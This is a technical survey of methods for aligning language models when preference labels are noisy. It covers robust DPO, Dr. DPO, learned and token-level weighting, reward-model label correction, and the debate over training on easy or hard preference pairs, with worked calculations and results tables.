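Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, corrected the loss without trying to identify the flipped pairs. Write L for the DPO loss under the recorded label and L′ for the loss under the opposite label. Their method, robust DPO, minimises

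[(1 − ε) · L − ε · L′] / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 20%, this is 1.33 · L − 0.33 · L′. A correctly labelled pair contributes 1.33 times the loss under the true label minus 0.33 times the loss under the false one, and a flipped pair contributes the same expression with the two losses swapped. In a mix of 80% correct and 20% flipped labels, the false-label terms cancel and the average is exactly the loss on clean data.

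In the gradient, the correction adds the same constant, ε / (1 − 2ε), to every pair's factor. With 20% flips the constant is 0.33, so the factor rises from 0.95 to 1.28 for a pair whose label the model gives a 5% probability, and from 0.05 to 0.38 for one at 95%. Flipped pairs therefore push the model harder in the wrong direction than they would without the correction, and the method relies on correct pairs outnumbering them. The ratio of 1.28 to 0.38 is about 3.3, the same as with the Bayes weights.

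The two methods differ once the model fits a pair very well. The Bayes-weighted pull fades to zero, but under robust DPO the pull never drops below 0.33, and the loss on a single pair falls without limit as its gap grows. A network that can fit every label separately will therefore increase the gaps on flipped pairs too. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by assuming bounded parameters.

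The correction breaks down as the flip rate approaches 50%, where the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. The multipliers are 3 and −2 at a flip rate of 40%, and 25.5 and −24.5 at 49%, so small random variations in the data cause large errors in the loss. The error bound for robust DPO grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε), and the amount of data needed grows with the square of that. The method needs about 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% noise as it does with clean labels, 25 times as many at 40% and 2,500 times as many at 49%.

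A wrong estimate of the flip rate also does more harm when noise is high. If the developer overestimates the rate by five percentage points, the false-label terms no longer cancel, and their average multiplier is −0.08 when the true rate is 15% and −0.5 when it is 40%.

In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, a sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched DPO's score on clean labels. The task was fairly easy because the researchers had dropped pairs of reviews with similar scores. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the real noise rate is unknown, they tried assumed rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% worked best. This weakly supports the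 suspicion that 39% is too high for that dataset.

Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced in the same year, needs no estimate of the flip rate. Its loss is

−β′ · log(average of σ(g)^(1/β′))

This gives each pair a weight proportional to σ(g)^(1/β′), so pairs the model already fits get more weight. With β′ = 1, the weight is the model's probability for the recorded label, and pairs at 5% and 95% influence training equally. With β′ = 0.5, the pair at 5% has a nineteenth of the influence of the pair at 95%. Larger values of β′ bring the method closer to ordinary DPO. The developer must still decide how far to trust the labels, but does so by choosing β′ instead of a flip rate.

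Wu and colleagues derive this loss from distributionally robust optimisation, which usually gives more weight to examples with high loss. Dr. DPO lowers their weight instead, because in noisy data a high loss may mean the label is wrong.

### Learning the weights during training

In July 2026, Qu and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network that learns how to weight pairs while the policy trains. It takes the policy's current reward gap on a pair and the sum of the two rewards, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Each training step has four parts:

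1. The policy makes a trial update on a batch of pairs, using the current weights.
2. The researchers compare the trial policy's preferences on a second batch with its preferences after machine translation of the prompts into Chinese and back. They use only pairs on which the policy is at least 60% sure.
3. The weighting network adjusts so that the trial update would have made these preferences more consistent.
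4. The policy makes its real update with the new weights.

The method needs no clean labels, since a preference that reflects a real difference in quality should stay the same when the prompt is reworded. A bias towards long answers would also persist, because rewording the prompt doesn't change the responses.

Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for one pass on two datasets, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and HH (Anthropic's dialogues), with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5.1 then compared the trained models' responses to 800 test prompts with those from plain DPO, and could declare a tie. In the table, the share of total weight on flipped pairs is calculated from the mean weights and the flip rate.

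| Dataset | Labels flipped | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Share of weight on flipped pairs | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% | 62% |
| TL;DR | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% | 61% |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% | 61% |
| HH | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% | 65% |
| HH | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% | 74% |
| HH | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% | 41% |

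With 20% of labels flipped on TL;DR, the weights cut the influence of flipped pairs by about half. With 40% flipped on HH, the weights were nearly the same for flipped and unflipped pairs, but the weighted policy still won 41% of comparisons and lost about 17%, with the rest tied. Most of that advantage probably doesn't come from identifying flipped labels, since Robust DPO, which isn't designed to identify them, also won 41%.

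Qu and colleagues also tested a fixed weight of σ(g), which is Dr. DPO's weight at β′ = 1 before rescaling. With 800 comparisons, each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The learned weights had clearly higher win rates than the fixed weight on TL;DR at 40% flips (61% against 49%) and on HH at 30% (74% against 64%). The two were within three points of each other on TL;DR at 30% and on HH at 20%. Training the weighting network on clean preference labels instead of translated prompts made little difference in most settings, but it did worse at the 20% flip rate on both datasets, perhaps because the small clean set was not representative.

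### Labels on single responses

Two other recent methods, from overlapping teams led by Licheng Pan, train a reward model to predict whether a response is good or bad. They use labels on single responses, such as a like or a rating, so they are only indirectly relevant to preference pairs.

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues presented in May 2026, drops part of the data at every training step. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch. One set pairs the responses with their recorded labels, and the other pairs them with the model's predictions. Two items match well if their texts have similar meanings and the label agrees with the prediction. The method matches only a chosen share of the data and gives the rest zero weight. A wrongly labelled response that closely resembles many correctly labelled ones matches poorly,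 so it tends to be dropped. The best share to keep was roughly one minus the noise rate, so the developer again needs an estimate of that rate.

The second method uses a small set of trusted labels. In *CleanRM* (October 2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues kept 5% of the training data clean and corrupted the rest. For each response, a small network estimates the chance that it was marked bad if it was good, and the chance that it was marked good if it was bad. The method uses these error rates to reverse the expected effect of the errors, and adjusts the network until the recovered labels match the clean ones on responses with similar meanings. Finally, the reward model trains on a corrected loss like that of robust DPO, but with separate multipliers for each response.

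In the CleanRM experiments, the chance that a label was flipped varied between responses. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative score means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | No correction | One error rate for all | SelectiveRM | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
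| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Using a single error rate for all responses achieved between a quarter and just over half of CleanRM's gain. Uniform corrections like robust DPO's may therefore recover much less when some labels are far more error-prone than others.

The corrected reward models also produced safer policies. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning against each reward model and tested it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Its safety score was 0.67 with no correction, 0.73 with SelectiveRM and 0.79 with CleanRM.

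These experiments differ from ordinary reward-model training in two ways that may favour the methods. The researchers allowed up to 600 passes through the data, with early stopping. A normal run of one or two passes gives the model less time to memorise errors, which leaves less for the methods to correct. The researchers also generated the flips from another model's predictions, and such errors may be easier for a network to learn than those of real people. Extending CleanRM to pairs remains future work.

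### Weights on individual tokens

A mislabelled pair can still contain useful text, and a correctly preferred response can contain mistakes. In November 2026, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, therefore moved the weights from whole pairs to tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. At each position, they take the token in the preferred response and the token in the rejected one, and rank both by probability among all the tokens in the batch. With d as the rejected token's percentile minus the preferred token's, expressed as a fraction, the weight is

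1.5 · e^(−0.3 · d)

A token position gets a lower weight when the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected token than to the preferred one. The weight multiplies that position's contribution to the reward gap, inside the sigmoid, whereas the other weights in this section multiply the loss.

With these settings, the weights can only range from 1.11 to 2.02, so PORT never comes close to removing a token. A constant weight of 1.5 would have the same effect as raising β by half. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the higher effective β rather than from weighting tokens differently, and a run with a constant weight would separate the two effects.

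With 30% of the labels flipped in AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, LLaMA2-7B reached an average gold reward of 2.66 with DPO, 3.30 with robust DPO, 3.39 with Dr. DPO, 3.68 with SamS, which selects the pairs to train on, and 3.82 with PORT. The gap of 0.14 between PORT and SamS is smaller than the standard deviation of PORT's score over three runs, which was 0.23. With Qwen3-4B, PORT and SamS scored about the same.

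Zhu and colleagues also give a guarantee that down-weighting helps against uniform flips, but it holds only if the flip rate exceeds the average probability the model gives to the wrong order on clean pairs. At the start of training that probability is 50%, so down-weighting a pair loses more good signal than noise. With 20% flips, the guarantee applies only once the model's average confidence in the correct order on clean pairs exceeds 80%.

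In a small test on 128 pairs, PORT slowed learning on the half whose two responses looked most alike to the starting model. A separate reward model's rankings matched the labels on 59% of those pairs, compared with 83% of the rest. The slowed half probably contains more wrong labels, but also many correct labels on hard cases.

### Why random flips are the easy case

Most of these experiments flip every label with the same probability, which *ROPO* (2024), another method for noisy preferences, calls the standard assumption. These flips have no pattern of their own, so they stand out by contradicting whatever general pattern the model has learned.

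This only helps a method that compares the model's prediction with the recorded label. Gao and colleagues tried a filter that kept pairs with a large gold reward gap, whichever response the label favoured. It did not help against random flips, which are as common among pairs with a large gap as among those with a small one. When errors were more likely on pairs with a small gap, the filter consistently improved the trained model, even at a threshold that removed more than half of the data.

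Methods that use the label are less effective against errors on closely matched responses. Zhu and colleagues compared random flips with flips whose probability depended on how close the two responses were, using Anthropic's data and a noise rate of 40%. With plain DPO, the share of safe responses was 0.38 under both kinds of noise. Dr. DPO raised it to 0.48 under random flips but only 0.44 under closeness-dependent flips, and PORT raised it to 0.53 and 0.49 respectively.

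The original labels also contain errors. If 20% of them are already wrong and a researcher flips 40% at random, some flips correct earlier errors, and the true noise rate becomes 44%. By the formula for robust DPO, this raises the data requirement from 25 to 69 times the amount needed with clean labels. Existing errors may be one reason why the weights in Qu and colleagues' experiments separated flipped from unflipped pairs less well on HH than on TL;DR. They also make the comparison less reliable, because some unflipped labels are wrong and some flipped ones are right.

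When labelling errors are systematic, a weighting rule can give wrong labels more weight than correct ones. Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs in which the longer answer is worse, and choose the longer answer in 800 of them. A model trained on these labels learns an 80% chance that the longer answer is preferred. If a developer assumes 20% random flips and applies Bayes' rule, the 800 wrong labels get a weight of 0.94 and the 200 correct ones a weight of 0.50. Refitting with these weights raises the model's preference for the longer answer to 88%. If the developer keeps updating the weights as the model changes, the preference climbs towards 100%, because a 20% flip rate fully accounts for the 200 dissenting labels. The arithmetic is the same if those 200 labels are sincere choices by people with different tastes, in which case the rule removes a minority view from the model.

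## Experiments on real preference data of uneven quality

Researchers do not know which labels in real preference data are wrong, so they estimate the quality of each pair, train models on different parts of the data and compare the results. Their usual estimate is preference strength, which most often comes from a reward model trained on the same questionable labels.

### Sorting pairs by estimated strength

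In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, each with the pairs in a different order. They measured the strength of each preference as the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, averaged over the ten models. This average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, which means the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

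Three pairs show what the strengths mean. In one with a strength of −5.86, the judge preferred "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test. In one with a strength of 0.003, a user asked for a running routine, and both responses asked what kind of running the user had in mind. In one with a strength of 9.16, the judge preferred a refusal to give a singer's home address over a response that supplied it.

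As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation set, which they had sorted by preference strength into groups of 500. Its labels matched the original labels on 96% of the strongest pairs, 54% of those with strength near zero and 16% of the weakest. This is better evidence than the votes of the ten reward models, which all learned from the same labels. But GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases, such as favouring longer answers, and in the example about studying, the rejected response is much longer.

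Wang and colleagues then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. The other six tenths all produced useful models, although the strongest tenth did not produce the best one.

The result for the weakest pairs follows partly from how Wang and colleagues identified them. These pairs conflict with the general pattern, so a model trained on them alone learns the opposite pattern, whether the judges were careless or had sincere but unusual tastes. For the same reason, flipping the labels of these pairs was likely to raise validation accuracy, as it did. The GPT-4 check makes error the more likely explanation for the most extreme pairs.

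Wang and colleagues tried three remedies: flipping the labels of the weakest 10% of pairs, smoothing labels, and adding each pair's strength to the loss as a margin. The margin lowers the gradient factor from 0.88 to 0.50 for a suspect pair with a strength of −2 and a gap of −2, and raises it from 0.02 to 0.50 for a strong pair with a strength of +4 and a gap of +4. It therefore works much like a weight, shifting influence from suspect pairs to strong ones.

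To test the reward models, they used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to train a policy against each one. The table compares how these policies and one trained against an ordinary reward model perform on prompts that test harmlessness.

| Change to the reward model's training | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed labels and margin | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| Flipped labels on weakest 10% | 66% | 24% | 10% |
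| Flipped labels and margin | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| Margin only | 22% | 72% | 6% |

Most of the benefit came from dealing with the suspect labels. Flipping them is riskier than giving them zero weight, because flipping helps only if more than half of the flipped labels were wrong. That is probably true of the pairs with the lowest strength, but flipping pairs with a strength near zero would only replace one set of roughly random labels with another.

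### Keeping the pairs with large differences

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from the fact that most datasets record one vote per pair. If a share p of judges would prefer response A, the ideal loss averages over both possible votes, with weights p and 1 − p. Training on a single vote for A uses −log σ(g) instead, and the two differ by

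(1 − p) · g

Lin and colleagues average the square of this error over the dataset and split the result into two factors, the average of (1 − p)² and the average of g². The first factor is small when p is high and similar across pairs. They conclude that developers should keep pairs with large and consistent differences.

The split is valid only if p and g are unrelated, but Lin and colleagues define p as σ(g). Without the split, a pair's squared error is zero at a gap of 0, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and then shrinks again, which would make evenly matched pairs the safest to keep. The gradient gives a better argument for the filter. On an evenly matched pair, the gradients from many judges' votes would cancel out, while the gradient from a single vote has a factor of 0.5 and favours whichever response that judge happened to pick. Collecting more votes is expensive, since it takes about 97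 to estimate an even split to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence.

Lin and colleagues train an initial reward model, rank the pairs by the absolute size of the reward gap and keep the top part. The absolute value ignores the label, so a pair with a large gap stays in even if its label contradicts the model's ranking. The filter therefore removes pairs that the model scores almost equally but keeps blatant errors like the one about studying for a test. GPT-4's labels matched the original labels on 83% of the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, and on fewer than half of the fifth with the smallest.

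They tested the filter on HH-RLHF by keeping between 40% and 90% of the pairs. As a control, they used random subsets of the same sizes. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives the win rates and, in brackets, the share of the data kept.

| Policy | All data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 65% | 62% (70%) | 70% (40%) |
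| Llama-2-7B, reinforcement learning | 80% | 80% (40%) | 90% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B, reinforcement learning | 64% | 69% (60%) | 75% (50%) |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 67% | 62% (90%) | 74% (60%) |

With 512 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points. Lin and colleagues also picked the best subset size after seeing the results, which favours both the filtered and the random subsets over the full data. But it favours the two kinds of subset equally, and the filtered subsets still beat the best random ones by 6 to 11 points.

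The filtered reward models ordered held-out pairs about as accurately as the others did, but they were more confident, giving higher probabilities to the preferred responses. The policies clearly improved, so held-out accuracy alone was not enough to detect the filter's effect. Performance fell again when the filter kept less than about half of the data, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning too simple a preference.

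### DORM: letting validation data choose the weights

*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) learns the weights from their effect on held-out data, rather than relying on someone to set a filter's threshold or choose a formula for what makes a pair good. Its reward model is trained with a squared-error loss to predict ratings from 0 to 4 on twelve attributes. Where a dataset records only a choice, the preferred response gets a 4 and the other a 0. The weights therefore multiply the loss on ratings, not the Bradley–Terry loss.

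The first stage gives every example a prior weight. The reward model scores the example several times with dropout switched on, so the scores vary. The variance of the scores is the uncertainty, u. The disagreement, q, is the distance between the label and the average score, divided by the range of the scores. The prior weight is

w⁰ = exp(u − γq)

where γ sets how strongly disagreement counts. Suppose five passes give scores of 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, and the label is 2.5. The variance is 0.08, and the disagreement is 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. With γ = 1, the weight is exp(0.08 − 0.625), or 0.58. If the label were 1, the disagreement would be 2.5 and the weight 0.09.

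Dividing by the range has the odd effect of lowering an example's weight more when the model is confident, even if its scores are equally far from the label. If the five scores all lay between 2.95 and 3.05, a label of 2.5 would give a disagreement of 5 and a weight below 0.01, so the example would be almost completely discarded. With an uncertain model, the same half-point gap would leave the example with more than half of its weight.

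Zhang and colleagues checked the rule on 1,000 hard examples, in which people had rated the two responses within a point of each other, and 1,000 noisy ones, made by adding random errors to the ratings. The hard examples had an average uncertainty of 0.23 and an average disagreement of 0.34, while the noisy ones had averages of 0.14 and 0.62. At these averages and γ = 1, a hard example gets a weight of 0.90 and a noisy one gets 0.62. The rule correctly gives noisy examples less weight, but they still have about two thirds as much influence as the hard ones.

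The second stage adjusts the weights by solving a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training with a given set of weights. The outer problem is to find the weights that minimise the trained model's loss on a validation set plus a penalty, β · Σ(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)², for moving away from the prior weights wᵢ⁰.

Solving this exactly would take a full training run for every set of weights tried. DORM avoids that by training two copies of the reward model side by side, and each step has three updates:

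1. The reference copy takes a step on the weighted training loss.
2. The main copy takes a step on the validation loss plus α times the weighted training loss.
3. Each weight changes in proportion to −[α · (main copy's loss on example i − reference copy's loss on example i) + 2β · (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)].

The copies differ because only the main one has to fit the validation data. If this makes it worse than the reference copy on a training example, that example conflicts with the validation data and its weight falls. Zhang and colleagues used α = 10, β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001 for the weights. With these settings, if an example's weight starts at its prior value and its loss is 0.9 on the main copy and 0.7 on the reference copy, one step would lower the weight by 0.002. The method needs only ordinary gradients, and it lengthened each pass over the data from about 2.4 hours to 3.5.

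The experiments used one weight for each of five datasets to save computation, so DORM as tested changes the mix of sources but can't target individual bad pairs. During training, the weight of HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings, rose from 0.26 to 0.32, and that of the synthetic Magpie data rose from 0.22 to 0.31. The weight of OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations, fell from 0.13 to 0.07. The weight of OffsetBias fell from 0.16 to 0.06, although its developers designed it to correct the biases of judge models. A low weight may therefore mean that a dataset differs from the others, and is weak evidence that its labels are wrong.

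### What DORM's scores can and cannot separate

With 50,000 training examples and 5,000 validation examples, DORM's 12-billion-parameter model scored 90.5% on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs and the forerunner of RewardBench 2. A standard reward model in the same comparison scored 86.4%. On its own, that gap could reflect differences in data or base model as well as the weights. Zhang and colleagues also ran the more useful comparison, with the same base model and data but equal weights:

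| Training method | 3,500 validation examples | 10,000 validation examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Prior weights only | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| Learned weights without the prior | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| DORM | 90.2% | 91.5% |

The prior weights alone add 1.1 points, and the full method adds about five or six. The equal-weight models also trained on the validation examples, so they did not have less data. But DORM's main copy takes a step on validation examples at every update, whereas the equal-weight runs mix them into the training data, where they make up 7% or 17% of the total. Some of the gain may come from this extra attention to the validation examples rather than from the learned weights. A run that kept the weights equal and trained on the same sum of validation and training losses would separate the two effects.

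Other results fit either explanation. Raising the number of validation examples from 3,500 to 10,000 improved the score as much as doubling the training set to 100,000. Zhang and colleagues also flipped random labels while training a 3-billion-parameter model, and DORM's lead over equal weights grew from 2.7 points with no flips to 3.6 points with 10,000 flipped labels. If the flips were spread evenly across the five datasets, reweighting the datasets could not have reduced their influence, so the 10,000 clean validation examples are a more likely cause of the growing lead.

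The improvement carried over to policy training. Zhang and colleagues had each reward model label the same 40,000 pairs, then used DPO to train a separate Mistral-7B policy on each set of labels. The policy trained on DORM's labels won 61.2% of comparisons against the one trained on the equal-weight model's labels, and 58.4% against the one based on prior weights alone. Another reward model, which scored 87.1% on RewardBench, judged the comparisons, so the results may not hold for human judges.

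### Methods that favour hard pairs

DORM's prior gives more weight to examples that the model is unsure about, while Lin and colleagues discard pairs where the preference is close. Researchers have disagreed for several years about which approach is better, and both sides report gains.

One argument for giving hard pairs more weight is that a reward model can overfit the easy ones. To reduce this overfitting, the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes an open language model, adapts focal loss, a method from image recognition that reduces the loss on examples a model already gets right. In the adapted version, the reduction starts once the reward model gives the recorded label a probability above 50%, and it grows with that probability. Below 50%, the weight stays at 1, so a pair that the model orders against its label has the same large influence on training as it would under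 the ordinary loss.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-DPO*, combine this idea with a measure of quality. The weight of a pair is the product of two parts:

σ(η · difference in quality scores) × (1 − p)^γ

The quality scores come from a strong model such as GPT-4o, and η is a scaling constant. The probability p, adjusted for response length and a required margin, rises as the policy fits the pair better. The weighting is meant to focus training on pairs that are clear to the scorer but that the policy has not yet learned.

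The second part affects a pair's weight far more than the first. The preferred response has the higher quality score, so the first part lies between 0.5 and 1 and can at most halve the weight. With γ = 3, the setting Peng and colleagues used, the second part is 0.86 when p is 5% and about 0.0001 when p is 95%, a ratio of nearly 7,000. If the scorer has ranked a pair wrongly and the policy has learned the correct preference, Omni-DPO therefore gives that pair a high weight. Dr. DPO instead lowers the weight of pairs the model fits badly.

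Peng and colleagues found that without the second part, the loss on held-out pairs showed overfitting, and that including it reduced the problem. They also found that plain focal weighting made DPO unstable, and so they introduced the length adjustment and the fixed margin. With Llama-3-8B, removing either part of the weight lowered scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
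|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| SimPO | 19.4% | 23.4% |
| Omni-DPO | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Omni-DPO without the quality part | 19.7% | 22.8% |
| Omni-DPO without the performance part | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| Omni-DPO without length adjustment | 5.2% | 2.7% |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that also adjusts for length. Omni-DPO scores 4.4 points higher than SimPO on one benchmark and half a point higher on the other. Some of that gain comes from an extra loss term that raises the probability of good responses. The weights seem to help a little, but much of Omni-DPO's lead over plain DPO has other causes.

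*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps only the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps under a DPO model. Across several datasets, this method beat five other ways of choosing 10% of the data.

### Methods that favour easy pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, reached the opposite conclusion. To measure each pair's difficulty, they split the data in half at random, trained a DPO model on each half and recorded its loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's losses. Models trained on different samples of the data learned the pairs in much the same order, which suggests that difficulty is a fairly stable property of a pair.

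Training on roughly the easier half of the pairs gave better policies than training on all of them, in tests with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets. On UltraFeedback, a large set of responses rated by a language model, including the hard pairs lowered win rates by 9.4% on average. The order of training mattered little, since shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them.

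Wrong labels are the most obvious explanation for why the hardest pairs hurt training. Gao and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller, carefully cleaned dataset. This did not help, and they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. But the test shows only that most of those labels were not wrong. If 30% had been wrong, flipping them all would have raised the error rate to 70%. In a more selective test on UltraFeedback, they flipped only labels that a strong reward model disputed, and DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by less than a point. Dropping the hardest half of the pairs raised it from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Those DPO baselines came from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gain. The selected data also tended to produce longer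 answers.

Their own explanation is that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. On the cleaned dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Wrong labels alone would not explain this pattern, since whether a label is correct doesn't depend on the model's size.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found a similar pattern using a different measure. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference in the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Groups with larger differences produced better policies. One reason may be that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar, since the loss depends only on the gap between their probabilities.

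Pang and colleagues first trained on the clearer pairs with DPO, then used ordinary fine-tuning to make the preferred responses in the 7,387 closest pairs more likely. This worked better than discarding the closest pairs, so a close pair can contain a good response to imitate even if the model learns nothing from the comparison. Similarly, Pan, Cai and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred responses matters most for DPO (*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, 2025).

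Two further studies favour easy pairs. *Less is More* selects pairs with large gaps for DPO and combines several estimates of the gap to reduce the effect of any one scorer's errors. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) is the most controlled comparison. It assumed access to an oracle, a reward model treated as always right, to separate difficulty from errors in the scores. Easier pairs consistently gave better results for reward models, DPO and the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, especially with small base models. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset, and the advantage remained when the estimates of difficulty were noisy.

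### Why close pairs usually teach less

A short calculation explains much of this evidence. Suppose the two responses differ in a single quality, such as accuracy, and each unit of it is worth one point of reward. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown number, gives the amount that one vote reveals about the worth of that quality:

σ(g) · σ(−g) · g²

| True gap | Chance that a judge picks the better response | Information from one vote |
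|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

Votes are most informative on moderately clear pairs. We learn almost nothing from a vote between two responses that hardly differ, and less from a vote on a very uneven pair because its outcome is predictable. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that training on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences did not produce the best reward model.

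But a pair can also be close because the responses differ a lot in ways that offset each other. If one response is 3 points better on accuracy and the other is 3 points better on clarity, the total gap is zero and judges split evenly. If the value of clarity is already known, one vote provides 0.25 × 3² = 2.25 units of information about the value of accuracy, more than five times as much as the best pair in the table. A filter based on the total gap removes this pair along with the two near-identical replies about running. It may therefore remove the pairs that matter most to developers who need a model to learn trade-offs, such as how much help to give with a risky request.

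### Telling useful hard pairs from useless ones

The two sides often mean different things by a "hard" pair. Lin and colleagues and Pang and colleagues call a pair hard when its responses are close in quality, whereas Omni-DPO's second factor depends on whether the current policy has learned the pair. Huang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* that measuring the gap between two responses with an outside scorer and with the policy can lead to contradictory judgements of the same pair. They propose measuring how far the policy's gap falls short of the outside scorer's. By this measure, a clear pair that the policy has already learned has little value, and so does a close pair that it has not learned.

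The measure works only if the outside scorer is right. When a strong outside judge and a model trained on other pairs both confidently contradict the label, the label is probably wrong, and it makes sense to give the pair a low weight or correct the label. When the outside judge clearly supports the label but the model still orders the pair wrongly, the pair may be especially useful for training, or it may be too difficult for the model. A small model that can't do the arithmetic in two worked solutions can fit the label only by memorising something incidental, such as the wording of one solution.

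Held-out loss helps separate these last two cases. If training on similar pairs lowers the loss on this pair, the model can learn the pattern and extra weight is reasonable. If the loss stays high for the small model but falls for a larger one, the small model probably lacks capacity. If the loss stays high for every model, the label may be an error or a correct exception like the pharmacist's, and only a second opinion from a qualified judge could settle which.

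The case for hard examples is stronger when training does not use fixed pairs of responses. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* studies GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. Training on the prompts that were hardest for the starting model gave the largest gains, up to 47%, and training on easy ones gave the smallest. The model learns nothing from an easy prompt if all its answers earn the same reward. This result does not contradict Wibisono and colleagues, because it concerns the difficulty of prompts, while they sorted examples by the gap between two responses.

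A difficulty ranking also depends on the model that produced it. When Gao and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model, the larger model improved, but somewhat less than it did with its own ranking. A larger model can learn from pairs that are too difficult for a smaller one, and pairs that were useful at the start of training can be fully learned by the end.

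## Simulated-judge experiments: weights that follow a changing model

A reward model can fail even if every label in its training data is right. Developers often collect pairs by sampling two responses from the starting policy, so the reward model learns which of those responses judges prefer. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, and the reward model has to score responses unlike those in its training data. Suppose the starting policy writes summaries of 20 to 40 words, and judges prefer the longer ones because they leave out less. The reward model may learn that longer is better. When the policy starts writing 100-word summaries, judges no longer prefer the longer ones, but the reward model still gives them higher scores.

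Paying judges to compare the policy's new responses is slow and expensive. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a way to adapt the reward model to the new responses during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes retraining the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to write than the starting policy was. This method needs no new labels or responses.

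Their argument applies Shimodaira's result that, given enough data, importance weights are best when a model can't represent the truth. They assume that a reward model can't represent a judge's preferences.

### A reward model in place of the judge

Testing this idea with people would require new judgements throughout training. Ackermann and colleagues instead used the gold-reward-model design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced, which has four steps:

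1. The researchers sample two responses to each prompt from the starting policy.
2. A strong gold reward model scores both, and the higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one.
3. A smaller reward model trains on these pairs.
4. The policy trains against the smaller model, and the gold model scores the policy's responses.

The policy never trains on the gold scores directly, so the researchers can see where the two models' scores diverge. In the main experiments, the gold model was Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter model that labelled 278,496 pairs of Reddit post summaries. The win rate is the share of test posts for which the gold model scores the policy's summary higher than a human-written one.

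The gold model always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred, so its labels contain no careless errors, circular preferences or disagreements between judges. This helps researchers isolate the effect of a changing policy. But real preference data combine a changing policy with noisy labels, and weights that concentrate training on a few pairs also amplify any labelling errors in those pairs.

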